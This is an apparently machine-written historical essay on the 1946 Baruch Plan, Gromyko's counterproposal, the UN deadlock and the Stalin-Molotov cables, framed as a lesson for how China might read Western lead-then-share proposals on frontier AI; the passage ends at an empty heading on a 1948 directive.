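# The Soviet Rejection of the Baruch Plan and How China Reads Western Offers on AI

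## The question and the American offer of June 1946

The Baruch Plan was an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Bernard Baruch, a financier who had served presidents since the First World War, presented it to a new United Nations commission on 14 June 1946. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs. It offered to stop making them, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge, but only after an international authority had taken charge of the world's uranium and of every plant able to make bomb material. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949.

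The episode bears on the general question of how a country that is behind in a powerful technology reads the leading country's offer to share it later, or to limit itself later. An honest offer and a ruse look much alike at the start, because in both cases the leading country keeps its lead for now and the other gets a promise.

The question has come back with artificial intelligence. Since 2024 some Western writers have proposed that the United States and its allies secure a lead in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and afterwards share the benefits or negotiate restraint. China would be behind under such plans. These are lead-then-share proposals, in which one side first secures or keeps a technological lead and promises to share benefits or accept limits later. One way to keep this lead is through chip export controls, the American restrictions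 on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

### The monopoly and the new commission

The American arsenal was tiny in mid-1946. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) lists two weapons for 1945, nine for 1946 and thirteen for 1947, but does not give the date of each year's count. Air Force Magazine's *Atomic Boom and Bust* (2010) plots the same series by fiscal year, which then ended on 30 June, so the nine probably describes the stockpile about two weeks after Baruch spoke. The number is approximate in any case, because each year's total is the previous total plus that year's output, without subtracting the two bombs used against target ships at Bikini atoll in the Crossroads test that July (Anders, Holl and colleagues, *The United States Nuclear Weapon Program*, 1983). The first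 means of delivery was a B-29 bomber carrying a single bomb (Norris, *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, 2013).

Very few people knew any of this. In a 1949 speech, Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the 1946 law that put American atomic energy under civilian control, asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. He complained that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others could answer. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reprints his remarks. A foreign government weighing the American offer in 1946 had no official figure for the size of the stockpile.

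The American experts who drafted the first version of the plan counted as part of the monopoly not only the bombs but also the plants, the stocks of uranium, the theoretical knowledge and the people who had done the work. They expected the monopoly to end, and estimated that the situation would have changed profoundly within five to twenty years, whatever Washington did. So the United States was offering to give up something that its own advisers thought it would lose anyway, though how soon and on whose terms was still undecided.

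The commission that heard the offer grew out of two meetings in late 1945. On 15 November, President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada called for international control of atomic energy. On 27 December, the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers, meeting in Moscow, proposed a United Nations commission to work on it. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* reports that the Soviet side accepted the American draft with one amendment: the commission would answer on security matters to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. The Americans had wanted it to answer to the General Assembly, which decided by majority and where most members were closer to Washington. Baruch's plan would later weaken the protection this amendment gave Moscow.

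The General Assembly set up the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) on 24 January 1946. The UN General Assembly's voting record for the resolution (1946) shows 47 members in favour, none against and four not voting. The UNAEC had a seat for each of the eleven members of the Security Council, and one for Canada whenever Canada was not on the Council. It could only recommend. Under the resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Establishment of a Commission* (1946), it had to make proposals on four matters:

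- the exchange of basic scientific information for peaceful ends
- control of atomic energy to the extent needed to keep it peaceful
- the elimination of atomic weapons from national armaments
- safeguards, by inspection and other means, to protect states that complied against states that cheated

The resolution called for the work to proceed in separate stages, each creating the confidence needed for the next. It did not settle whether the weapons should be eliminated before or after the safeguards were in place, and much of the quarrel of June 1946 was over that question.

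### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

The United States had agreed to the commission before it had a plan to propose. In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes gave the task of developing one to a committee under Dean Acheson, his under secretary, and the committee appointed a board of five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, chaired the board. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, provided expertise in physics, and the other three members were company executives. After about seven weeks of nearly full-time work, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) delivered *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

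The board began, as most people did, with the idea of a treaty outlawing the bomb and a corps of inspectors to enforce it. Its members concluded unanimously that such a system offered no prospect of security. Their first reason was that producing nuclear power and making a bomb involve most of the same steps, starting with mining uranium, so a country with an honest power programme has already done much of the work for a weapon. A treaty that forbids only the final steps therefore depends on that country keeping its word.

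Inspectors would also have to know as much as the people they were inspecting. They could not search effectively for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of, and an agency that only policed others would fall behind in a fast-moving science. It would also have trouble hiring, because the job was essentially auditing and looking for bad faith. The board cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which separates out the explosive form of uranium, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check individuals as well as meters, and keep track of where scientists worked. The board thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. A government that feared its neighbour was cheating would also have a strong reason to start cheating itself, which would increase suspicion further.

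They proposed taking the dangerous work out of national hands. It helped that uranium is the only material found in nature in any quantity that can sustain a chain reaction, so controlling it would close off the other routes to a bomb. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium deposits and run the mines and refineries. It would build and operate the reactors and separation plants that made bomb-grade material, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. Countries and private firms could do safer work under licence, such as making radioactive tracers for medicine, running small research reactors and, some years later, running power reactors on "denatured" fuel. This fuel is mixed with a substance that makes it unusable in bombs unless the substance is removed, which takes considerable effort.

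If the Authority controlled all uranium mining, any other uranium mine would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what its owner intended. The board did not claim that this removed the need for access. The Authority's geologists would need the right to survey any region, and to re-survey it as knowledge changed. For suspect sites outside the Authority's normal rights of entry, the board suggested applying to the International Court.

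The plants would be spread across many countries, so that a government that seized those on its own soil would gain no great advantage over the others. The board acknowledged that, from other nations' point of view, having every large plant in the United States left them no security except American good intentions or secret atomic projects of their own.

The report was deliberately much vaguer on timing. Barnard and colleagues separated steps that had to follow a fixed order for the plan to work from steps whose order governments could negotiate. Control of raw materials had to come first, while the date on which the United States would stop making bombs was negotiable. Acheson's committee stressed in its covering letter that the plan required production to end "at some stage" but did not require this at the outset or at any specific time, and that the American government would decide when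 to stop under its own constitutional processes.

### What Baruch proposed

Truman named Baruch chief negotiator on 17 March 1946, the day Acheson's committee sent the report to Byrnes. Baruch had wanted to write his own plan and disliked being tied to one that was already public, but after several months of argument he adopted most of it.

In his speech to the UNAEC, reproduced in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch proposed that states begin by negotiating a treaty to serve as the charter of an International Atomic Development Authority. The treaty would set out the Authority's powers and either the stages by which control would take effect or the way to move from one stage to the next. During the talks, the United States would release only the information needed for a reasonable understanding of its proposals. It would release more once states had ratified the treaty.

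The Authority would, as one of its first tasks, survey all the world's uranium and thorium, which it would then bring under its "dominion". It would manage all production of fissionable material in dangerous quantities, own the product, hold the sole right to research explosives, and spread plants and stockpiles around the world. Inspection would mostly be a by-product of this work, as in the report, and the Authority's staff would need free entry and exit everywhere to carry out their duties.

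Under Baruch's plan, the United States would disarm only after two conditions were met. States had to agree on an adequate system of control, including renunciation of the bomb, and put it into effective operation. They also had to set up punishments for breaking the rules. Then the manufacture of bombs would stop, existing bombs would be disposed of under the terms of the treaty, and the Authority would have full information on how to produce atomic energy. Baruch did not say who would decide when the system was adequate. The charter could have settled this, but from the offer as it stood in June, a Soviet reader could reasonably suppose that Washington meant to decide.

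*The United States presents the Baruch Plan* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2009) says the United States would have kept its atomic monopoly until every part of the plan was in effect and working. This is close to the plan's text on bombs, but it goes too far for the rest of the monopoly, because Baruch also promised to yield national control of atomic activities to the Authority step by step, as each stage required.

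Set beside the report, the speech is a little looser on ownership. The consultants wanted the Authority to conduct all uranium mining itself, while Baruch left the form of control over each type of deposit to depend on geology and economics. He also warned that the public had overrated denaturing as a safety measure. The large change was punishment. The report contained no penalties. According to the Department of Energy its drafters had kept silent on purpose, to avoid terms that implied distrust of the Soviet Union. They relied on warning time: if a country seized a plant or opened an illegal mine, the others would see it early enough to act, alone or together. Baruch thought that no public would believe in a treaty without teeth, and pointed to earlier renunciations that had failed. He named five offences for which the treaty should fix serious and near-certain penalties:

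- illegal possession or use of a bomb
- illegal possession or separation of material fit for one
- seizure of the Authority's property
- wilful interference with its work
- dangerous projects without its licence

### The veto

Penalties raised the problem of the veto. The Security Council of 1946 had eleven members, five of them permanent: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China (then under the Nationalist government; the People's Republic was founded in 1949). Any decision beyond procedure needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members, so any one of the five could block a proposal by voting against it. This rule covered both sanctions and the use of force, so the United Nations could not lawfully punish a permanent member, or any state that a permanent member chose to protect.

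Baruch asked for an exception to the veto, limited to atomic violations. Without it, a great power caught building bombs could veto its own punishment. He told the delegates that "the bomb does not wait upon debate" and argued that once the Authority had plants in many countries, a government that seized one might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

The exception to the veto would have applied to the United States too, but the Soviet Union had more to lose. The United States could expect a friendly majority in most votes, so the veto was the Soviet Union's only sure defence against being outvoted. Five days after the American offer, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, rejected any change to the veto and proposed banning the bomb first.

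It is also doubtful that the clause would have added much security. If a great power had armed in defiance of the treaty, the other powers would have had to choose between fighting it and accepting it, and a lawful vote in New York would not have made that choice much easier. The consultants' warning time would have given them the same choice. But the clause did turn a scheme for joint management of uranium into one under which a majority could authorise force against the Soviet Union.

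### Who would have held what, and when

The plan was a staged transition in which the order of each side's obligations determined who was exposed and when. The first heavy Soviet obligation would come at the raw-materials stage, when foreign geologists would travel the country and the Authority would take over its uranium. The United States would have the same duty at the same time, but it would still have its bombs, its plants and its bomb laboratory. Barnard and colleagues regarded this as a merit. They wrote that the United States would be in a favourable position with regard to atomic weapons if the plan broke down at any time during the transition.

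The offer also carried risk for the United States, because knowledge could not be taken back once released. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might cut as much as a year from a rival programme that would otherwise need five, though it seriously doubted that any country except Britain and Canada could complete one that quickly. The Soviet Union exploded its first device about three and a half years after that estimate, without any help from the plan.

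The largest American concession also depended on decisions that the negotiators could not make themselves. Baruch offered it subject to "our constitutional processes", so the Soviet government would have opened its territory in the early years and then waited for a later American government and Senate to act. Congress was meanwhile legislating with different aims. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, made the common defence and security the paramount objective of the American programme. Anders and colleagues take this to mean that developing and testing weapons came first.

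The order of the exchange below is a rough reconstruction from the report, its covering letter and Baruch's speech. Neither plan set dates. The Soviet entries are partly inferred, because both documents refer to "nations" in general and set no separate terms for Moscow.

| Stage | United States still holds | United States discloses or gives up | Soviet Union still holds | Soviet Union discloses or gives up |
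|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks in the UNAEC | All bombs, plants, uranium and know-how; bomb production may continue | Discloses the theory needed to judge the proposals | No bomb; its own atomic project, its uranium and a closed territory | Nothing specified |
| States ratify the charter and found the Authority | Bombs, plants and uranium; bomb production may continue | Discloses most remaining scientific knowledge, but no bomb design; gives up its veto over atomic penalties | Its project and its uranium, until the charter's later stages | Gives up its veto over atomic penalties |
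| Authority takes control of raw materials | Bombs, the production plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, the Los Alamos laboratory | Discloses all it knows about uranium and thorium supplies; gives up control of its own | Any plants and laboratories it has built | Opens its territory to survey; discloses its deposits; gives up control of them |
| Authority takes over production | Bombs, until the treaty's terms for disposal apply; Los Alamos | Discloses industrial know-how; gives up Oak Ridge and Hanford | Any weapons research; probably gains Authority-run plants on its soil | Gives up any reactors and separation plants that count as dangerous |
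| Authority takes over explosives, with the whole system in operation | No bombs; Authority-run plants on its soil; experienced staff | Stops making bombs, if it has not already done so; disposes of its stock; discloses bomb design to the Authority | No bombs; probably Authority-run plants on its soil | Gives up any weapons research |

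## Gromyko's counterproposal and the deadlock at the United Nations

Baruch wanted a working system of control in place before the United States gave up its bombs. On 19 June 1946, at the second meeting of the UNAEC, Andrei Gromyko instead proposed a treaty that required the bombs to be destroyed first and contained no system of control.

Gromyko's *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946) is only three pages long. The states that joined would promise:

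- never to use atomic weapons, whatever the circumstances
- not to produce or store them
- to destroy all their stocks, finished or unfinished, within three months of the convention coming into force

The draft described any breach as a very grave international crime against humanity but left punishment to national law, giving each state six months to pass severe penalties for violators. The convention would take effect once the Security Council had approved it and half the signatories, including all five permanent members, had ratified it. Washington could therefore have stopped it by not ratifying.

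The duties were formally the same for every country, but only the United States had any stocks, so in practice the three-month deadline applied to it alone. Control was to come later. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (1946), a New Zealand press report on the speech, lists control of the peaceful uses of atomic energy second, after the outlawing of the weapons.

At the same meeting, six of the twelve members (Australia, Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico) announced that their governments approved of Baruch's proposals. *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (Smith, 1946), a cable from the American ambassador in Moscow, said that the Soviet newspapers of 21 June had reported this and quoted Gromyko at length. The newspapers had not yet told their readers what Baruch's plan contained.

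### The Soviet objections

The UN Atomic Energy Commission passed the two proposals to its committees. After five informal meetings in early July, the Australian chairman, H. V. Evatt, listed what still divided the members. They disagreed on whether to outlaw the bomb in a separate convention or as part of a general plan, on what controls the plan should include, and on how the controls would relate to the United Nations. The commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) gives his list. Gromyko explained the Soviet position later that month in Committee 2, which included all twelve members and was responsible for examining systems of control. The committee met in private, but summaries reached the press.

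On 24 July Gromyko rejected the American proposals. Washington wanted atomic energy to be under international rather than national jurisdiction. Gromyko answered that sovereignty was a cornerstone of the United Nations and that interfering with it would threaten the organisation's existence, according to the Otago Daily Times's *Russia Rejects Plan* (1946). He also argued that an independent control agency was incompatible with the Charter, because the Security Council already had full power over atomic energy and should take all the final decisions. This legal argument would also have kept those decisions in the one body where Moscow could block them.

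Gromyko was equally firm on the veto, saying that any proposal that weakened it to any degree would be dangerous, perhaps fatal. He was replying to a memorandum in which the United States argued that the veto existed to protect nations and should not be a shield for "deception and criminal acts". The memorandum, which the UN Atomic Energy Commission printed with its report, went further than Baruch's speech. Under Article 51 of the Charter, a state that suffers an armed attack may defend itself without waiting for the Security Council. The Americans suggested that the atomic treaty define "armed attack" to include certain steps that come before dropping a bomb. A Soviet official could easily have read this as legal cover for a strike on a country that had started building a bomb.

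Gromyko made the complaint about foreign ownership most clearly in June 1948, when he told the Security Council that the Baruch Plan would set up a kind of international trust to produce atomic energy, in which American financial and industrial monopolies would give the orders (UN Security Council, *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting*, 1948). The American plan gave companies no such role. But the Authority would have owned and run plants on Soviet soil, and at the start it would have had to find most of its experienced managers in the United States, the only country that had built large plants.

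Soviet and allied speakers also feared being outvoted. In November 1949 the Czechoslovak delegate, Vladimír Clementis, argued in the General Assembly that a "super-trust" owning the world's atomic resources would inevitably be run by a dominated majority (UN General Assembly, *Two Hundred and Fifty-Fourth Plenary Meeting*, 1949). The fear had some basis, since half the UNAEC had backed the American plan within five days of hearing it, and ten of the twelve members voted for a version of it in December 1946. Nothing suggested that an Authority with similar members would vote differently.

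On 31 July Gromyko said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that no inspection could guarantee peace, which depended on states co-operating and keeping their treaties. The Ashburton Guardian's *Atomic Energy Control* (1946) adds that he objected to being told, in effect, to accept the American plan or have no convention at all. The Acheson-Lilienthal board had shared his doubts about inspection, but Gromyko also rejected the board's remedy, international ownership. That left him relying on good faith, although he told the same meeting that nobody questioned the need for some kind of control.

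### Molotov's speech

The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, took the Soviet case against the Baruch Plan to the General Assembly on 29 October 1946 (UN General Assembly, *Forty-second Plenary Meeting*, 1946). He said the plan suffered from "a certain amount of egoism". He argued that it called for early control over atomic production in every country and made this control look international, but that its real purpose was to protect the American monopoly "in a veiled form".

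He told the Assembly that the monopoly would not last, because nobody could keep science and scientists under lock and key. He also doubted the bomb's military value, since it had destroyed two towns but had not yet been used against troops. He cited a recent statement by Stalin that atomic bombs could not decide a war. He warned that atomic bombs used by one side might meet "atomic bombs and something else from the other side", but did not explain what the something else was.

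Molotov's two main claims are in tension. If the American monopoly was going to end soon and was of limited use anyway, a plan to preserve it was hardly a great threat. But together the claims make a good argument for waiting, because a government that expects the other side's advantage to disappear has little reason to make concessions to remove it.

Gromyko also argued that there was no reason to postpone the ban, since the Assembly had already declared that atomic weapons should be eliminated, and that only a ban would create suitable conditions for discussing control. He described the campaign against the veto as an attempt by one group of states, led by the strongest, to dominate the others.

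### Who would go first

Each government wanted the other to make its largest concession first and accept the risk of doing so. Under Gromyko's draft, the United States would have destroyed its whole stockpile within three months and then waited for talks about inspection. During that time, no foreigner would have had the right to look for a Soviet bomb project. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have let in foreign surveyors while the United States still had its bombs.

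The two sides' risks were not quite the same, though. Gromyko's draft prohibited making or storing weapons but did not cover the material inside them. The United States would have kept its plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford and the people who ran them, so it could have started building bombs again if it caught Moscow cheating, but the cheating would have been hard to detect. The Soviet government could have left the Baruch Plan halfway through, but the surveyors would already have known where the Soviet uranium was.

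Washington's standard objection was that nobody could enforce a ban without verification. According to the American text of December 1946, which Gromyko cabled to Moscow (Wilson Center, 1946), a convention that only outlawed the bomb could neither ensure that atomic energy stayed peaceful nor protect honest states from cheats. In 1949 the American delegate, John Hickerson, went further, telling the General Assembly that a plan without effective control would be worse than none because it would give an aggressor a chance at an early military advantage and everyone else a false sense of security.

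Gromyko first defended his proposed convention by precedent, reminding Committee 2 on 26 July 1946 that states had managed to conclude conventions against weapons such as poison gas. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, replied by listing prohibitions that had failed, including those on poisoning wells and dum-dum bullets. He said thirty countries had signed the 1925 protocol against gas and bacteria, yet all the major states had continued research and held large stocks before and during the war. The Otago Daily Times's *Soviet's Proposal* (1946) reports the exchange. The protocol was van Kleffens's best example, but by his own account it prohibited only the use of gas, so the stocks did not violate it. This hardly helped Gromyko, though, because his convention would also have banned production and storage, which are much easier to hide than use and which the gas protocol did not cover.

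Gromyko replied more fully in the Security Council in June 1948. He said the American argument would count against every international agreement, since any treaty might be broken, yet states kept making agreements because normal relations were impossible without them. He also argued that control made no sense until states had agreed on its purpose. In his view the only possible purpose was a ban, so the ban had to come first, and inspection could then help carry it out.

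I do not find the comparison with other treaties convincing, and neither did most of the delegates.

The victim of an ordinary treaty breach can usually respond once it is discovered, but a government that had secretly built atomic bombs might reveal them by using them. On 31 July 1946 Gromyko clarified that violators would not face only their own courts, and said that the Security Council could impose sanctions. But any permanent member could veto sanctions, and the permanent members were the states most likely to build a bomb.

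### The vote of December 1946

While the politicians argued, the scientists on the UNAEC's Scientific and Technical Committee considered whether effective control was possible. On 26 September they unanimously adopted a report that found no scientific reason to think control was technically unfeasible. The Soviet member voted for the report with the reservation that the committee had limited information, so most of its conclusions were hypothetical. The report did not address whether control was politically feasible.

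The Soviet Union changed its public position on control that autumn. In late October, Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Moscow decided in November to add inspection bodies under the Security Council to its disarmament proposals, which the Americans were attacking for lacking provisions for control.

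On 14 December the General Assembly unanimously passed a resolution on reducing armaments. It placed the control system within the Security Council's framework, as Moscow wanted. It also called for conventions on control and inspection that would include the prohibition of atomic weapons, which was closer to the American idea of a single package. It did not specify whether the controls or the prohibition should take effect first.

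By then Baruch was pressing for a decision. The UNAEC had agreed in November to report by 31 December, when some of its members would change, and on 5 December he submitted his findings and recommendations for the report. The UNAEC accepted their underlying principles on 20 December. Gromyko took no part in the drafting that followed. A week later the Working Committee, which included all twelve UNAEC members, approved all of the text except the passages that denied violators a veto. It could not agree on those and left them to the full commission.

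On the afternoon of 30 December, ten members of the UNAEC voted to adopt the report and send it to the Security Council: the United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and nobody voted against. The Polish delegate, Oscar Lange, explained that some passages lacked the agreement of the five great powers, which he thought essential, but that he recognized the commission's work. Kihss (1946) covered the meeting for the New York Herald Tribune in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*.

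The UNAEC decided by majority, but the ten votes only adopted a report to the Security Council and placed no obligation on any state.

In his speech that day, Gromyko accepted that control and inspection bodies should decide by majority where appropriate, under their own rules. This brought the two sides closer, since Moscow was no longer claiming a veto over the bodies' daily work. He still insisted on a veto over punishment and again asked for an early convention to ban the bomb.

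The report also specified that the UNAEC would decide when one stage was complete and the next could begin, a question Baruch had left open in June. Formally, this answered the suspicion that Washington would judge its own disarmament, but the commission had just backed Washington by ten votes to none.

### The inspection proposals of 1947

The Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, did not adopt the plan. In March 1947 the Council asked the UNAEC for a second report, and the commission resumed its debate.

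The Soviet case now centred on timing. Gromyko complained that the Americans had a detailed programme for controlling raw materials but would give no date for controlling the plants that made nuclear fuel, and put that question off as one of "stages". He had a point, because the American plan started with raw materials, which every country had or hoped to find, while the large fuel plants were in the United States.

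During 1947 Gromyko proposed that inspection of all such plants begin as soon as the relevant convention or conventions took effect. Other delegations wanted the control agency to exist before inspection started, and he agreed. They also wanted inspection of mines and fuel plants to begin together, and he told the UN Security Council a year later that he had accepted this too. With these concessions, the Soviet Union was offering to open its mines and plants at the same time as the Americans opened theirs, but only alongside a ban on the bomb.

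On 11 June 1947 the Soviet delegation presented a fuller scheme. An International Control Commission within the framework of the Security Council would have an internationally recruited staff and its own rules of procedure. Its inspectors would have access to any enterprise that mined, produced or stored atomic materials. They could examine its records, weigh and analyse its stocks, and demand explanations from its government. They would visit periodically and carry out special inspections if they suspected a breach of the ban.

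This proposal was a real change from the draft of June 1946, which had no inspectors, but it was still very different from the majority's plan. Governments would keep their mines and plants and could do unrestricted peaceful research. The commission could recommend punishments to the Security Council, where the veto applied. States would conclude the control convention in accordance with the convention banning the bomb, so the ban still had priority.

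Hickerson later summarised the American answer for the UN General Assembly. He said that periodic inspection of declared plants was not enough, and that inspection had to be continuous and inspectors had to be able to search for undeclared plants. Like the Acheson-Lilienthal board, he held that even this would not be enough while governments kept the explosive material themselves. His description of the Soviet scheme was a little unfair, because the scheme did allow special inspections on suspicion, but the scheme still left the material in national hands.

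### The stalemate of 1948

When the UNAEC sent its third report to the Security Council on 26 May 1948, neither side had changed its position on ownership, the veto over punishment or whether the ban should come first. In a speech on 16 June, Gromyko blamed the United States for the failure. He accused its leaders of wanting to keep producing bombs without limit and to use them to put political pressure on other states, above all the Soviet Union. American representatives said they would accept a ban if Moscow accepted their plan for control, but Gromyko treated this condition as a disguised refusal of the ban.

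The majority turned to the General Assembly, where no country had a veto. In November 1948 the Assembly approved the UNAEC's plan as the necessary basis for control. The vote gave the American side the endorsement of most of the world's governments, but could not bind the Soviet Union.

A year later the Assembly was still debating the same points, although the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb in August 1949. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Vyshinsky, quoted the letter that accompanied the Acheson-Lilienthal Report in March 1946 as evidence that Washington never meant to disarm until it was sure nobody else could make a bomb. Hickerson replied that the letter was written before any actual plan existed. He said the majority's plan would remove nuclear fuel from American and Soviet weapons at exactly the same moment. Clementis complained that the majority still avoided committing to when the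 ban would take effect. A French and Canadian draft resolution asked the permanent members to keep consulting.

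## Why Stalin refused: archives and historians

Gromyko and Molotov objected in public to almost every part of the Baruch Plan. Their speeches do not reveal whether they would have accepted a different plan, because a government that dislikes the terms of an offer and a government that would refuse any offer can make the same speech. There are three common explanations for the refusal:

- Moscow objected to the terms, above all the order of the stages, foreign ownership and the loss of the veto.
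- Stalin wanted his own bomb and would have built it whatever the terms.
- Washington made an offer that it did not expect Moscow to accept.

All three explanations could be true at once, but they predict different evidence. If the terms were the obstacle, Soviet leaders should have discussed in private which changes would make the plan acceptable. If Stalin wanted a bomb regardless, his bomb project should have continued at full speed, and Soviet leaders should have discussed in private how to look reasonable and avoid blame. Evidence that Washington did not expect agreement would have to come from American officials' private remarks and their readiness to bargain. Washington's low expectations would explain why the talks failed, but they would explain Stalin's refusal only if he knew or guessed what the Americans were thinking.

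### The bomb project and the spies

Stalin launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, the month the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The programme began ten months before Baruch's speech, so it was not a reaction to his plan. The early start does not prove that Stalin would have refused to stop. The United States was also making bombs while offering to give them up, and Stalin could have been building his own as insurance while he waited to see how the talks turned out.

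Stalin did not slow the Soviet atomic bomb programme during the negotiations. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a working paper from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, report that both countries' programmes continued unhindered. They also cite the historian Vladislav Zubok's estimate that the Soviet programme cost more than the American one in absolute terms. This was a huge expense for a country devastated by the war.

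Espionage helped the Soviet bomb project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, passed information to Moscow. Stalin had decided to copy the American method, so technical details were especially useful. The US government published some of them itself in August 1945 in the Smyth Report, an official account of how the bomb worked and how it was developed. The Soviet secret police had the report translated and printed 30,000 copies. Soviet readers compared the first two editions and found that the second left out a reference to an unexpected "poisoning" of the Hanford reactors. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, this discovery may have helped the Soviet project.

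All this made Baruch's offer less valuable to Moscow. The plan would first have given the Soviet Union scientific information, and it was already getting a lot of that from spies and published books.

The technical secrets would not have told Stalin whether Truman meant to disarm, but public sources gave him reasons to doubt it. The covering letter to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, public since March 1946, left it to Washington to decide when to stop making bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, argued that Moscow had only two cards to play: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. He thought Washington was asking to see both before deciding "whether we want to continue to play the game". Wallace also attacked Baruch's position on the veto in September 1946, and the attack was widely publicised.

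### The cables between Molotov and Stalin

The historian Sergey Radchenko obtained a set of documents from Stalin's personal files, and the Wilson Center published them with an introduction by David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb. Most are cables between Molotov and Stalin from the last months of 1946. Molotov was in New York for the General Assembly, and Stalin was staying at Sochi on the Black Sea and using the code name Druzhkov. The documents begin four months after Gromyko's answer to Baruch, so they show what the two men cared about once the talks were under way, but do not record the original decision to reject the plan.

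On 12 October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation at the UNAEC, wrote to Molotov and to Lavrentii Beria, who was in charge of the bomb project. Holloway reports that Skobeltsyn wanted the delegation to give up its "passive defense" and take a more active position. He thought the Soviet case was weak because Moscow seemed to oppose the whole idea of verification and control. He was critical of the American plan too, and wrote that year that any international organisation in control of atomic energy would probably be American in reality.

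Molotov did not act on this at first. On 27 October, in *Cable Nos. 97-98* (1946), he asked Stalin to approve four points for his speech to the Assembly. They called for a general reduction of armaments, with a ban on the military use of atomic energy as a "top priority task", to be carried out by the Security Council, but did not mention inspection. A handwritten note on the cable records that Stalin agreed. The next day Stalin answered 31 questions from the United Press news agency. UPI (1946) reported his statement that the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb or similar weapon, which was true. In the same answers he called for strict international control, within about a day of approving a proposal that included none.

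On 7 November, in *Cable No. 198* (1946), Molotov told Stalin that the American delegate and press were "bombarding" the Soviet proposals for saying nothing about international control. "In view of this", he proposed a fifth point, which would set up permanent control within the Security Council system, with special inspection bodies. He did not argue that inspection would make the Soviet Union safer or say what the inspectors would be allowed to see. But he reminded Stalin that earlier Soviet disarmament proposals had included inspectors, so the idea was less of a departure than it looked.

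Stalin agreed two days later, in *Incoming Cable No. 2030* (1946), but wanted to separate atomic weapons from other arms. He wrote that control of the atomic ban "can and should be constant", but that control of ordinary arms should end once states had made their reductions, because after that it was "not to our advantage". This is the best evidence in the cables that Stalin could accept permanent atomic inspection, because he was writing secretly to his own foreign minister and had no audience to impress. Moscow would have given up little, though, because only the Americans had bombs to inspect and it would have kept its veto in the Security Council.

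The rest of the cable is about tactics. Stalin suggested adopting the American proposal on control as an addendum to the Soviet one, so that Moscow could call the whole text a "Russian-American proposal". He also told Molotov to keep the instructions on the veto internal and to stress in speeches that the Soviet Union had never misused it.

Later that month Stalin had a chance to learn more about the American position. On 20 November Vladimir Dekanozov (1946), the deputy foreign minister, reported a conversation with Ambassador Smith, who had told him that Truman was interested in atomic control and had asked to see Stalin when he returned to Moscow. The published collection does not include a reply.

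On 25 November Molotov sent *Cable Nos. 423-424* (1946), with a new version of the fifth point that provided for a temporary commission for ordinary arms and a permanent one for the atomic ban. He suggested leaving out the words that showed the first commission was temporary, because they would make the Soviet position easier to criticise. Stalin's whole answer, in *Incoming Cable No. 2151* (1946), was "I agree". The two men were hiding a limit on the inspection of ordinary arms, so this exchange is poor evidence that they were insincere about atomic inspection.

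*Cable Nos. 512-515* (1946), which Molotov sent at the start of December, is more revealing about atomic weapons. The Americans had submitted their own draft resolution on arms reduction, and Molotov was willing to accept it as a basis. He wanted to add the two commissions but would drop them "as a last resort". He called the point on atomic weapons the most important. He wanted the Assembly to ask the Security Council to speed up work on a convention banning these weapons, and he would vote for the American draft only if it included this change.

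In the same cable Molotov was more flexible about the veto than Soviet speeches suggested. He accepted an interpretation of the American position that he had read in the New York Herald Tribune, under which a great power could veto a disarmament convention while states were drafting it but could not use the veto to escape its obligations after signing. He reasoned that Moscow would lose little because it would sign only what it agreed with. He was evidently not counting on a convention, since he added "if such a convention becomes a fact at all". But Gromyko was still demanding a veto over punishment at the end of December.

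Stalin approved most of this on 3 December in *Incoming Cable No. 2209* (1946) but rejected one of Molotov's additions. A UN committee had asked states to report by 1 January 1947 on the troops within their borders. Molotov wanted to replace this request with a duty to report on all forces, but only when the Security Council was discussing reductions. Stalin thought the manoeuvre was "too transparent" and that the other side would expose it. He saw no point in "granting the partners an easy victory".

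Holloway acknowledges that Stalin and Molotov followed the negotiations closely, but he does not think this means they considered an agreement possible or even desirable. In his view, Stalin was building a bomb and also wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly, so it made sense to criticise the American plan and offer as coherent an alternative as possible. The cables fit this interpretation well. In them, the two men discussed wording, criticism and who would get the credit, but never asked what the Soviet Union might gain by accepting some form of international ownership. They also did not discuss slowing the bomb project, but that proves little because they would hardly have done so in cables to New York.

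### The directive of November 1948

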